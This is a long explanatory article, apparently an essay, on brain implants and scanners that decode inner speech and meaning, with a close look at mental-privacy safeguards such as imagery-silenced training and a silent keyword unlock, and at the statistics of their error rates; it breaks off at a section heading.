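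At most two of the study's four participants took part in each of these three tests, and only T16 took part in all three. The team analysed all the tests afterwards. For the counting and thinking tests, they used decoders trained partly on inner speech, whereas the leading systems are trained only on attempted speech and may pick up less inner speech.

No other group appears to have repeated the three tests. Anyone can reanalyse the public recordings of the arrow and counting tasks, which would check the methods but not whether other people's brains behave the same way. Replication is also scarce in research with scalp electrodes. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) points out that no published deep-learning decoder had been evaluated on more than one dataset of inner speech, and sets out to test a single decoder on three.

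The most direct challenge from 2026 concerns whether the motor cortex normally carries inner speech at all. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, consider this unsettled. They write that most earlier research suggests a person must try to speak before the speech-motor cortex becomes active enough to decode, and that the results from Kunz and colleagues complicate this view. They suggest that some of the disagreement may come from differences in which neurons the electrodes sample. This is plausible, since the results varied so much between arrays even within the same study. That variation also means a new user could not know from these four people how much of their own inner speech an implant would pick up.

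### People differ in how much they think in words

People differ in how much inner speech they have, which adds to the uncertainty from electrode placement. Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, told The New York Times (2025) that many people have no idea what an inner voice is. She has one, though her husband doesn't. Daniel Rubin, who co-wrote the study, says in Harvard's *A deeper read of unquiet minds* that he always has an internal monologue, but that people who mainly use sign language may picture hand movements instead.

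Inner speech can also take unusual forms. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a pilot study of people who have lost some of their language ability, most participants reported frequent inner speech. One man said he sometimes saw the words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing them. He was unaware of his language problems, so his account may not be reliable. If it is accurate, a decoder that relies on speech sounds might pick up less of this kind of inner speech, although silent reading also activates the motor cortex in the implant users.

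Control over inner speech varies too. *Momentary dynamics of inner speech varieties, auditory verbal hallucinations, and affect* used experience sampling, in which people report what is going on in their minds at different times of day. Participants with schizophrenia spectrum disorders reported more inner speech than healthy participants and rated it as less controllable. People with these disorders might find it particularly hard to keep silent words out of a recording.

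Everyday inner speech is also more personal than anything in the arrow and counting tasks. *Individual Differences in Frequency of Inner Speech* (Ren, Wang and Jarrold, 2016) measured how often people used inner speech to criticise themselves, encourage themselves, manage what they were doing and assess social situations. Nobody has tested whether an implant picks up this kind of self-talk. It may be harder to decode than counting, since people can abbreviate what they say to themselves.

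Fedorenko praised the study as a "methodological tour de force" but called the output from open-ended prompts "mostly garbage". She thinks that much spontaneous thought is not made up of well-formed sentences. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who also had no part in the study, was most excited by the counting results, because they suggest that some people use language for much more than communication. Kunz and colleagues allow for both possibilities and suggest that decoding may work only for concrete uses of words, such as counting, verbal memory and recalling lyrics.

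We would expect gibberish if spontaneous thoughts are not sentences, but also if they are sentences and the recording is too poor to read them. The decoder got at least a quarter of the words wrong even when participants imagined sentences from a screen, so poor recordings must explain some of the gibberish. Better implants should help to separate the two explanations, and Rubin expects the next generation to fit ten times as many electrodes into the same space. If the recordings are the main obstacle, spontaneous thoughts should become easier to decode, along with counting and imagined sentences. If Fedorenko is right, counting and song lyrics will become easier to decode, but most other thoughts will remain unreadable to any decoder that assembles the sounds of words.

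## Decoders that read meaning, images or plans

A decoder that works from meaning can pick up thoughts that aren't in words. Speech implants record from brain areas that control the mouth, so the activity they detect usually has some connection with speaking. Areas that handle meaning are active whenever someone follows a story, watches a film or remembers a holiday, whether or not they want to tell anyone. A system can wait for a user to decide to attempt speech, but people don't make a comparable decision when they understand something.

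### Working backwards from text to brain activity

The best-known decoder of this kind, described in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023), comes from the University of Texas at Austin. It uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and oxygen in the brain. fMRI needs no surgery, but the person has to lie still in a scanner. The signal rises and falls over about ten seconds after a burst of neural activity, so a single brain image can reflect more than 20 words, as Freeman (2023) explains in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. This makes it impossible to read off one word after another.

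The researchers therefore worked in the opposite direction and predicted brain activity from words. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. For every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, the researchers fitted an encoding model:

predicted response = X(W) β

X(W) represents the meaning of a passage W as a list of numbers taken from a language model. The researchers used the 16 hours of listening to estimate the weights β, which link those numbers to the voxel's activity.

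To decode a new recording, the decoder uses the language model to generate several ways to continue the text so far. The encoding model predicts how this person's brain would respond to each one. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the recording, then repeats the process to extend them. If the text so far is "I don't have my", the language model might generate "keys", "phone" and "licence". If the next few seconds of the recording look like this person's usual response to talk of driving, the decoder keeps "licence".

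As with speech implants, the decoder combines neural evidence with a language prior, so its text is fluent even when it matches the original poorly. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the output closely matched the meaning of the original about half the time. In the most widely quoted example, a storyteller said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, and one listener's decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". At the same point in the story, the second listener's decoder described someone who needed a licence so that "my mom could have me out of the house", and the third's described someone phoning a friend for a lift. All three outputs picked up the subject of driving but invented most of the details.

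NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the researchers could reproduce most of the decoded text using only the prefrontal region, or only a region towards the back of the brain. Keeping a device away from one area would therefore do little to protect the meaning of what someone hears.

### Imagined stories and silent films

The team then used the same decoders, trained only on listening, while participants imagined telling one-minute segments from five stories. The researchers could tell from the output which story it was, but the text was much looser than for stories people heard. One segment describes a walk along a dirt road, past timber houses and up a small rise to a temple. For that segment, one participant's decoder produced a walk "in the direction of a house on a hill", while another's produced a plane journey with a friend. Because the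 researchers had chosen the stories, this test, like the imagined sentences in the implant studies, shows little about how well the decoders would work on unprompted thoughts.

The film test is more informative about unintended capture because the task didn't require words. Participants watched three short Pixar animations without sound. Parts of the decoded text were more similar to the films' audio descriptions for visually impaired viewers than chance would explain. For example, while the screen showed storks delivering babies and kittens, one decoder described a woman getting on a bus with a toddler.

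Much of the rest had no obvious connection with the films. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* points out that decoders always do worse on a kind of material they were not trained on, such as films instead of speech. The language prior then supplies the missing text, often as first-person anecdotes. During the stork cartoon, another participant's decoder produced the phrase "when i got caught smoking weed again". Anyone who treated the output as a transcript of the viewer's thoughts would have read this as a confession.

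People have some control over what a semantic decoder picks up through what they pay attention to, though attention wanders and they can't always choose what catches it. *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes playing several speakers at once and telling participants which one to follow. The decoder reconstructed the speech of the speaker they were following.

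The most direct test of unintended capture would be to decode people who are doing nothing in particular. Alexander Huth, who led the research and was one of its three main subjects, and first author Jerry Tang think this should be off limits, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. They also oppose decoding people who don't know it is happening, and any use where the person cannot check the result.

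### Cooperation and resistance as safeguards

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a person has to cooperate while researchers train their decoder, and whether a person can defeat a decoder already trained on them.

To test whether a decoder needs the person's cooperation in training, Tang and colleagues built decoders from other people's data. They took recordings from seven people, lined up the brains using the surface of the cortex, and trained a decoder for each test participant on the other six. They then decoded a story the participant had listened to. The output was fluent but had almost nothing to do with the story. They describe the performance as "barely above chance" and conclude that the person's cooperation is needed.

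To test whether participants could resist the decoder, researchers had them listen to a story while silently naming and imagining animals or telling themselves a different story. The decoder, which had been trained on many hours of their own data, could no longer recover the story they were hearing.

This is good evidence that people who know about the decoder and make the effort can hide what they are hearing for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that they can hide what they are thinking, because the researchers tested resistance on stories that participants heard. The decoder can also partly read a story told silently, so a participant who resists by silently telling a different story may replace one readable thought with another. That helps someone with a specific secret much more than someone who wants to keep all their thoughts private.

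The participants were also unusually well placed to resist. One of them led the project, and they all knew exactly when the scanner was on. Nobody can keep up a tactic like naming animals all day. Resistance also has to happen during the recording, so it can't protect a scan that someone decodes years later with a better model. Tang warned when the study came out that these results "could all change as technology gets better".

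### An hour of silent films instead of 16 hours of stories

The need for cooperation in training weakened first. The early decoders may have failed on new people because they matched brains by anatomy. People's brains have much the same specialised regions, but not in exactly the same places.

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, instead matched brains by their activity. They played the same stories or silent films to a new participant and two reference participants. They then fitted a converter, a set of linear models that predict the activity of each voxel in a reference brain from the activity in the new participant's brain. When the new participant heard a different story, the converter translated their brain activity into the activity expected in each reference participant, and the reference participants' decoders turned that into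 text. The researchers combined the two sets of predictions.

They ran this with three people, treating each in turn as the new participant. The table compares the results with those of a decoder trained in the usual way on the person's own data. The scores measure how closely the decoded text matched the meaning of the real story, in standard deviations above chance.

| Decoder | Data from the new person | Score |
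|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own data | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Transferred, matched on stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| Transferred, matched on silent films | 70 minutes of films | 8.3 |

With about an eighth of the data, the transferred decoders reached 54% to 60% of the full score. The scale measures how far the text was from chance, so these percentages are not the share of meaning recovered. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives a better idea of the quality with an example. The storyteller said she was a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knew she didn't want to stay there. The decoder, matched on films, produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by something about taking orders.

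Tang and Huth published the full study in 2025. Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, says that training now takes an hour of silent films instead of 16 hours of podcasts. Airhart adds that the system still works only with people who willingly take part in training, and that they can spoil the results by thinking about something else. The 2024 paper relies on the 2023 study for both points and reports no new test of resistance.

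The new person still has to lie motionless in a scanner for about an hour and watch the films, but agreeing to that doesn't mean agreeing to have one's language decoded. Tang and Huth note that when researchers can match brains on one kind of material and decode another, participants may have no idea what their data could reveal. For example, someone who joined a study of how the brain responds to cartoons would have supplied the data a language decoder needs.

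In principle, the matching could happen afterwards, because the new person and the reference participants must be recorded watching the same films, but not at the same time. A laboratory with an old scan of someone watching a known film could show that film to its own reference participants later. To decode anything other than the film, it would also need a scan of the person thinking about or listening to it, and differences between scanners might interfere.

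The amount of data needed may keep falling. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) transferred maps of where the brain represents different concepts, using 20 to 24 minutes of data from each new person. Encoding models are the part of the decoder that has to fit the individual brain, though the study did not test decoding. The maps improved when the researchers used more reference participants or more data from each, so a transferred model can get better without further help from the person it describes. Most of the gain came from adding a second reference participant.

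This work has a medical purpose. People with aphasia often report knowing what they want to say but being unable to say it. They may also be unable to follow the 16 hours of podcasts used to train a decoder. In *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*, Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) transferred decoders from healthy people to two people with aphasia, one of them severely affected, and recovered the gist of films and stories. The researchers have yet to show that the decoder can recover what someone with aphasia wants to say. If it can, some users will find it hard to correct a wrong sentence or to object to one they never meant to share.

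### Whether resistance would work against an implant

The fMRI results do not establish that people with implants could defeat decoding in the same way. The need for cooperation in training does not protect them, because they have to train the decoder to speak with it, and once trained it can also decode anything else it can pick up.

Resisting a decoder may also work differently with implants than with fMRI. Each fMRI image covers several seconds, so a distracting task blurs together with the story. Implants record far more quickly, so words from the distraction and the private thought might show up one after the other. A speech implant also responds to silent words, so a user who silently named animals might see those names on the screen.

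Kunz and colleagues did not set out to test resistance, and their results are mixed. T12's brain activity revealed less about the arrows when she memorised them as images, but the decoder still produced words when T15 and T16 tried to clear their minds. In a proper test, researchers would ask implant users to hide a known thought, such as a number, while the decoder was running, and would compare several ways of hiding it.

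### Signals that come before awareness

A person cannot resist a system that detects something before they know about it. Two reports in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) suggest that implants can do this.

Years after a 2008 car crash paralysed her from the neck down, Nancy Smith received implants in her motor cortex and in her posterior parietal cortex, an area associated with reasoning, attention and planning. She played simple tunes, such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", by imagining she was pressing keys on an on-screen piano, and said it felt as if the keys "just automatically hit themselves". Richard Andersen, the neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology who led the trial, says the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to.

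The article calls this kind of signal "preconscious", which could mean either that Smith did not yet know which key she would choose, or that she knew but had not yet started to imagine pressing it. The second seems more likely with a familiar tune, since anyone who knows "Twinkle, Twinkle" knows the next note well in advance. In that case, the implant detected her plan early but revealed nothing she didn't already know.

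To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when she became aware of her choice, and the article doesn't describe measuring this. Researchers usually ask people to note the position of a moving clock hand when they first feel the urge to act. These judgements are imprecise, which matters when the whole gap is a fraction of a second. Smith's remark about the keys doesn't settle the question either, because it may only mean that the piano responded faster than she expected.

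The other report comes from Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel over the motor cortex. Users select options on a screen by imagining moving a foot. According to its chief executive, Tom Oxley, the company has found an error signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option, and slightly before the user notices the mistake. If so, this is a clearer case than Smith's, because the system would have information about the user that the user did not yet have. But Synchron has not published the work, and the article gives no figures for how often the signal is correct or how early it comes. It also does not explain how the company determined when users noticed their mistakes.

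The information is fairly harmless, and most users would probably be glad to have their slips corrected. But a system that corrects them automatically acts before the user has decided anything. Oxley says the company now has to work out how to use the signal.

Mistakes are also unusually easy to study. Once the user has picked the wrong option, researchers can label the brain activity that came before it as leading to a mistake. They have no such label for an unconscious wish or fear. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who works on decoding psychiatric symptoms, makes a similar point about the field's bolder predictions, saying that what an implant can decode depends on training data that is hard to obtain.

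Plans and calculations that people are aware of are easier to detect. Andersen's team also recorded from the parietal cortex of someone playing blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of each card, others to the running total of the hand, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. The player didn't have to speak or try to speak. An implant placed in this area to control a cursor could therefore record its user's calculations as well as where they wanted the cursor to go.

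### Recordings from outside the head

For now, the size of an fMRI scanner is probably the best protection against semantic decoding, since nobody can be scanned without noticing. A portable alternative, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), uses light to measure the same changes in blood oxygen in less detail. The Texas team blurred their fMRI data to imitate this lower resolution and found that the decoder got worse but still worked. Huth told Scientific American that the result "doesn't get that much worse". But blurring doesn't imitate the other problems of using a headset on someone who is moving around. Huth was also describing expensive research equipment, and consumer fNIRS headsets have far lower resolution.

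Consumer products that use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, can already estimate general states such as alertness, tiredness and anxiety. Decoding words from EEG is much harder. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (August 2026) attempted this with one person, who read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for 48.7 hours while 19 dry electrodes recorded EEG for about 240,000 word presentations. The researchers randomly changed the font, size and colour for every word so that a decoder could not succeed just by recognising the word's shape on the screen.

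For each word, the decoder ranked the candidates from a pool of 512 presentations. The correct word was in the top ten more often than chance would predict, for fairly rare words as well as common ones. The result depended partly on vision, because the advantage for individual words shrank by about a third when the researchers removed the electrodes over the back of the head, where the brain processes what people see.

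Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the recording time added about the same improvement, so the next gain of that size would take another 49 hours and the one after that nearly 100. Researchers could improve accuracy further by recording volunteers for longer, but this would be a slow way to develop a mind-reading headset. A company whose headset also tracked what its wearers were reading could collect labelled data faster, because nobody would have to sit through an experiment.

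Reading a word also produces a much more reliable signal than thinking one. An earlier study by Csaky and colleagues (2025), described in the same paper, used only five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Decoders identified 30% to 40% of the words when a participant read them silently, but performed at about chance when the participant imagined them. The realistic concern with scalp recordings at present is therefore that they reveal what someone is looking at and how alert they are, more than what they are silently saying.

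Magnetic recordings give a somewhat clearer picture. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the decoder's wrong guesses were often close in meaning to the correct word. For "night", its top five guesses were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". A decoder can therefore reveal the subject of a text while getting many of the words wrong. But the researchers had again presented these words themselves.

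### Pictures in the mind

Reconstructions of mental images look more alarming than decoded text because modern image generators can turn a brain scan into something like a photograph. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed this research in *Seeing Without Seeing* and compared published results for five decoders on tests in which human judges chose the picture that matched the reconstruction. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for pictures people were viewing. The decoders also ranked differently, so the best method for viewed pictures may not be the best for imagined ones. The studies were not designed for comparison, and the reviewers treat these numbers as a rough guide.

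Imagining something produces weaker brain signals than seeing it, and the signals match more closely in general content than in visual detail. A decoder is therefore more likely to recover that someone is picturing a beach than which beach it is. An image generator will still supply a particular beach, with waves and umbrellas. This is the visual equivalent of the language prior, and it may be more persuasive because people tend to trust photographs. Zhang and colleagues cite research that produced convincing reconstructions from scrambled brain data by generating many images and picking the best. They recommend replacing the real brain signal with an uninformative one and checking how much the picture changes. If it hardly changes, the picture came from the generator.

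All the reconstructions that researchers had scored against a target image used fMRI, and in every case participants were recalling a picture they had already seen. Pictures that people make up themselves are harder to test because, as with spontaneous inner speech, there is nothing to compare the result with. As a partial solution, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving people instructions precise enough for a computer to draw the correct image by rule. This would allow a fair test of imagined scenes that nobody had seen before, but not of images that come to mind uninvited, which people would have the least chance to hold back.

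## Training a decoder to ignore silent speech, and unlocking it with a thought keyword

Nobody can hold back every silent word all day, so a speech BCI needs safeguards that don't depend on constant effort. Kunz and colleagues developed two. The first, for BCIs that decode attempted speech, trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. The second, for BCIs that decode inner speech and so can't ignore it, keeps the decoder locked until the user silently says an unusual phrase.

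### A signal that marks the attempt to speak

To ignore inner speech, a decoder needs a feature of the recording that distinguishes it from attempted speech. The patterns for individual words are a poor guide because an imagined word produces a smaller version of the same pattern as an attempted one, so a weakly attempted word might look much like a vividly imagined one. The researchers therefore looked for a difference in the overall level of activity that did not depend on the word.

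The first seven-word test could not show whether neurons fire differently during attempted and imagined speech, because participants did each kind of speech in a separate block of trials. If a neuron fired 20 times a second in a block of attempted words and 17 times a second in a later block of imagined words, the drop could have happened because the person was no longer trying to speak or because the neuron's firing rate had drifted over time.

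The researchers ran a new test with the same seven words and all four participants, but mixed attempted, imagined and heard words in random order within each block. Drift then affects all three about equally, and subtracting the block's average leaves the differences between them intact.

Let c_a be the average activity across all the attempted words, and c_i the average across all the imagined ones. For one array, each is a list of 128 numbers. The motor-intent dimension is the direction from c_i to c_a, written as a vector of length one:

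d = (c_a − c_i) / ‖c_a − c_i‖

To find out what information this direction carries, the researchers removed it. From each recording x, they subtracted the part that lies along d:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

Here is an invented example with two numbers instead of 128. Suppose "ban" produces (8, 9) when someone attempts to say it and (5, 5) when they imagine saying it, while "though" produces (6, 9) and (3, 5). The averages are (7, 9) for attempted speech and (4, 5) for inner speech. They differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). For attempted "ban", x · d is 12, and subtracting 12d leaves (0.8, −0.6). Imagined "ban" leaves the same numbers, and both versions of "though" leave (−0.48, 0.36). The two words are still easy to tell apart, but the remaining numbers no longer show whether the person attempted or imagined them.

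The real data showed much the same pattern. In T12, T16 and T17, the shift between the attempted and imagined versions of a word was about as large as the differences between words, and in T15 it was larger. Kunz and colleagues trained classifiers to choose among 14 options: seven words, each either attempted or imagined. The classifiers rarely confused attempted and imagined speech when the motor-intent dimension was intact. After it was removed, they more often mistook an attempted word for its imagined version, or the reverse.

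After the removal, word accuracy, the share of trials in which the classifier chose the right word in either kind of speech, stayed about the same. Behaviour accuracy, the share in which it chose the right kind of speech, fell significantly in all four participants. The classifiers still did fairly well overall, possibly because inner speech also produces smaller patterns, a difference the invented example leaves out.

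T17's results are the most useful for interpreting the signal because his mouth doesn't move even when he attempts to speak. His recordings still showed the same separation, so the signal can't depend on movement. It seems to reflect the intention to speak, and it can apparently persist after someone loses the ability to speak.

Removing the dimension was a way to study it and would not protect anyone, because a BCI without it would read private and intended words just as well but be worse at telling them apart.

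### Labelling inner speech as silence

Kunz and colleagues call the usual approach "imagery-naive" training because the network is trained only on attempted speech. Their alternative, "imagery-silenced" training, adds imagined sentences labeled only with the silence token. For example, when a participant attempts to say "I need my glasses", the label is the sentence's phonemes, but when the participant imagines saying it, the label is silence. Because the same sentences appear in both sets, the network can't use the words to predict the label and has to learn some other difference between attempted and imagined speech.

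The team tested this on sentences from the 50-word vocabulary, recorded from T12, T15 and T16. For each participant and each kind of training, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and tested them on the last 30 sentences. They counted an imagined sentence as a failure if the network produced anything except silence at any point. This is strict, because a single stray phoneme might never become a word on the screen.

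Imagery-silenced training largely preserved the word error rate for attempted speech, and Kunz and colleagues conclude that it "robustly prevents false outputs during inner speech". After adjusting for differences in timing, they compared the scores the networks gave each phoneme when a participant attempted a sentence with the scores when the participant imagined it. The two sets of scores rose and fell together with the usual training but were much less correlated with imagery-silenced training. The network therefore suppresses most of the private content before the language model can turn it into a fluent sentence.

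NINDS, the US government institute that funds research on neurological disorders, says the training prevented the decoding of inner speech while still effectively decoding attempted speech. The imagery-silenced decoder was tested on recordings. No participant used it in real time, and Kunz and colleagues say the method still needs that test.

The offline test was also small, with only 30 imagined sentences. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Training ten networks shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky starting point, but all ten were tested on the same 30 sentences.

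Another problem is that participants attempted and imagined these sentences in separate blocks, whereas the researchers had mixed the two kinds of speech in the single-word test to rule out drift. A network could have learned to recognise some feature of the block, such as which electrodes were noisy, and used it to trigger silence. Subtracting each block's average removes the simplest such clue, but not all of them. These clues would stop working in everyday use, where people switch between thinking and speaking within seconds. Testing the decoder on attempted and imagined sentences in random order would show whether it had relied on them.

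Drift may cause more trouble in a BCI that runs all day. The team's real-time decoders correct for it by continually adjusting to recent activity. But the motor-intent signal is a difference in average activity, so the correction could cancel part of that signal. If a user thought in words for an hour without trying to speak, the correction might shift the baseline to that level of activity, and the next silent sentence would look more like an attempted one. How much this matters depends on how quickly the correction adapts.

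The training also covered only sentences that participants were asked to imagine. A network that has learned to ignore these sentences might still respond when a person counts, hears a conversation in the room or reads a newspaper. Engineers could record examples of each and label them as silence too, but they can't collect examples of every thought a person might have.

A network that learns to ignore weaker versions of speech might also begin to ignore real attempts if a user's signals fade as their disease progresses. T17's results are somewhat reassuring, because his attempts to speak still stood out from his inner speech after he had lost all control of his mouth. But he took part only in the single-word tests, so his results don't show whether an imagery-silenced decoder would work for him.

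Newer decoders may have more need of training to ignore silent speech. *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface* (Zhang, He and colleagues) describes a single neural network that turns brain activity into sentences without a separate phoneme stage. It builds on an encoder whose internal representations transfer to both attempted and imagined speech. This is useful for people who want to communicate silently, but a decoder for attempted speech that used the same encoder might respond more readily to silent words unless its developers trained it not to.

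### How the keyword works

Imagery-silenced training can't help people who use an inner-speech BCI, because the words they want to send and the words they want to keep private are both inner speech. Kunz and colleagues instead had T12 unlock the decoder with a silent password, "chittychittybangbang". They chose it because its sounds are complex and people rarely say it.

T12 saw sentences from the 50-word vocabulary and said them silently by imagining the movements of speech. Some randomly chosen sentences had an asterisk in front as a cue to say the keyword silently first. For training, the researchers labelled those recordings with the keyword's 14 phonemes followed by the phonemes of the sentence, so the network learned the keyword in the same way as any other word.

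They also added the keyword to the language model's vocabulary and trained the model on two copies of its text, one ordinary and one in which every sentence began with the keyword. The model therefore assigned equal probability to a sentence beginning with or without the keyword, and the brain activity had to determine which it was.

The system then decoded everything T12 said silently, but withheld all output unless the language model detected the keyword. The paper doesn't describe a phrase for locking the system again. Each trial contained one sentence, and the system was locked again when the next trial began. In the team's other sentence tests, T12 pressed a button when she had finished.

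A home user would need some way to lock the decoder again. A button is reliable but requires movement, and a second silent phrase could go undetected just as the first can. The decoder could also lock itself after a pause, but a short wait would cut off people who stop to think mid-sentence, and a long one would give their next thoughts time to appear on the screen.

The researchers tested the keyword unlock in real time on 40 sentences, each once with the keyword and once without. They counted a trial as correct if the system produced output after the keyword, or produced nothing when there was no keyword. The system was correct in 79 of 80 trials, an accuracy of 98.75% (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

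The combined figure doesn't reveal what went wrong in the remaining trial. It could have been a false unlock, in which the gate opened although T12 had not said the keyword, or a missed unlock, in which she said it and the gate stayed shut. If it was a missed unlock, there were no false unlocks in 40 trials, and the true rate could still be as high as 7%. If it was a false unlock, the true rate could be as high as 11%. (Both limits are one-sided 95% bounds.)

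The 98.75% also doesn't measure how well the BCI decoded the sentences. When the keyword correctly unlocked the system, the word error rate was 43.45%, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. T12's error rate had been 24% with the same vocabulary about a year earlier. The keyword didn't necessarily cause the higher error rate, since the decoders and their training data were different.

The decoder could detect the keyword much more accurately than it could decode words because detection was an easier task. The keyword phrase had 14 phonemes, so the decoder could get several wrong and still recognise it. The keyword could also appear only at the start of a trial, and it appeared in exactly half of the trials, which matched the rate built into the language model.

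The test was harder than everyday life in one way, because during the trials without a keyword T12 was deliberately saying a sentence in her head, which probably produces a stronger signal than a passing thought. But those sentences used only 50 common words, and everyday thought is more varied. The test also didn't include anyone else saying the keyword. Listening to speech and silent reading both activate this part of the motor cortex, so hearing someone sing the theme song of *Chitty Chitty Bang Bang* might unlock the system.

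Regular use could also weaken the keyword, because a phrase that someone silently says dozens of times a day is no longer rare in their thoughts. Just wondering whether the BCI is locked could bring the phrase to mind and unlock it.

### RuxyTrace's test of the same safeguard

In December 2026, researchers at RuxyTrace tried the keyword unlock with a different kind of decoder, according to SecurityLab's Russian news report *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* (2026). They used Kunz and colleagues' public recordings and Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download.

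Qwen normally takes text as input. RuxyTrace trained a small additional network to convert the signals from 128 electrodes into the kind of numbers Qwen uses internally, and fed those numbers into the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers. It did not retrain Qwen or decode the signals into words first. The small network needed about 1,000 recordings from the person whose speech it would decode.

Qwen reproduced 21 of 100 imagined sentences exactly, including "I need my glasses", and was off by one word in another 23. On average, it recognised about half the words. To check how much of the output came from Qwen alone, the researchers replaced the recordings with those of other sentences. None of the results then matched the original sentence exactly, so the exact matches depended on the brain activity.

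The researchers also asked Qwen to choose which of four descriptions fitted each sentence. It was right 62% of the time if it first wrote out the sentence, but only 25% of the time if it didn't, the same as guessing. Qwen could therefore identify the meaning only after putting the sentence into words. This fits the evidence that electrodes in the motor cortex pick up something close to the sounds of speech, though RuxyTrace may simply have trained its network in a way that favoured transcription. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, also worked with this method but reproduced far fewer sentences word for word.

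When RuxyTrace added the keyword unlock, the system blocked all 33 recordings that it was not supposed to decode. It unlocked for only 35 of the 47 recordings that contained the keyword (74%). Overall, it made 68 correct decisions out of 80 (85%), compared with 98.75% in the original test.

The totals match, but these can't be the same 80 trials, because the original test had 40 of each kind. The public file from Kunz and colleagues contains recordings from both training and the real-time test, so RuxyTrace may have used a different mixture. The gap between 85% and 98.75% could come from the choice of recordings as well as the decoder.

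SecurityLab concludes that the mechanism protected privacy within the limits of the experiment, which were narrow. RuxyTrace worked only with archived recordings in which the volunteer had deliberately imagined sentences from a familiar list, and was not used to decode stray thoughts or memories.

### How often a lock might open by mistake

Blocking all 33 recordings rules out only fairly high rates of false unlocks. If the true rate is p and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no false unlocks in 33 trials is (1 − p)³³, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.09. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, using a one-sided 95% bound.

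The number of false unlocks per day is what matters to a user. Suppose, for illustration, that someone silently says 1,000 phrases a day, or about one for every minute they are awake.

| True rate of false unlocks | False unlocks per day | Chance of seeing none in 33 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90 | 4% |
| 1% | 10 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 97% |

A keyword lock that opened by mistake ten times a day would pass RuxyTrace's test nearly three times out of four, though it would do little to protect privacy. Even an error rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most experiments, could let a private thought reach the screen every day.

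To show with 95% confidence that the false unlock rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a false unlock, or 75 sessions of 40 trials each. Home use could provide the data much faster, because a user producing 1,000 phrases a day would reach 3,000 in three days. Showing that false unlocks happen less than once a month would take about 90,000 phrases without one, or three months of use.

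Such a study would avoid the main difficulty with measuring spontaneous thought, because nobody would need a transcript. Users would only have to report each time the gate opened when they had not meant it to, and they could do so without revealing their thoughts as long as the researchers did not keep the output.

Engineers can reduce false unlocks by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss the keyword more often. Suppose the detector scores every phrase, and the gate opens if the score passes a threshold. In this example, with invented numbers, ordinary phrases score 0 on average and the keyword averages 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

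| Threshold | False unlocks per 1,000 ordinary phrases | Missed unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 50% |

At the lowest threshold, the keyword nearly always works, but the gate opens by mistake 23 times a day. At the highest, it opens by mistake about once a month, but the user has to think the keyword twice on average.

Engineers could set the threshold by adjusting the language model. In T12's test, the model treated the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent. Someone who unlocked the system 50 times a day and silently said 1,000 other phrases would use the keyword once for every 20 of those phrases. If engineers gave the model these more realistic odds, the brain activity would have to favour the keyword 20 times as strongly before the gate opened.

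RuxyTrace's system missed 26% of keywords and had no false unlocks. A good detector with a strict threshold would produce this result, but a worse detector could too. In the invented example, a threshold that misses 26% of keywords allows a false unlock every two or three days. If the average scores were 3 apart instead of 4, a threshold with the same miss rate would allow about ten a day. A test with 33 trials would usually show no false unlocks in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to run many more trials and report both kinds of error at several thresholds.

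A missed unlock is usually less serious than an accidental one, because the user can try again. If a system misses 26% of keywords and each attempt is independent, two attempts will both fail about 7% of the time. But if an attempt fails because the user is tired, the next may well fail too. Someone who needs help breathing doesn't have time for several tries, so a BCI with a strict lock should have another way to call for help.

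Better separation between the keyword and everything else would reduce both kinds of error at once. Users could attempt to say the keyword and then imagine the rest of the sentence. The motor-intent signal would then help distinguish a deliberate unlock from thinking about the keyword or hearing someone else say it. Users would need the effort of attempted speech for only one phrase. Kunz and colleagues tested the keyword only as inner speech. They describe their safeguards as "initial explorations" and say that speech BCIs may need further measures as more people use them.

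### What gets through a lock that works

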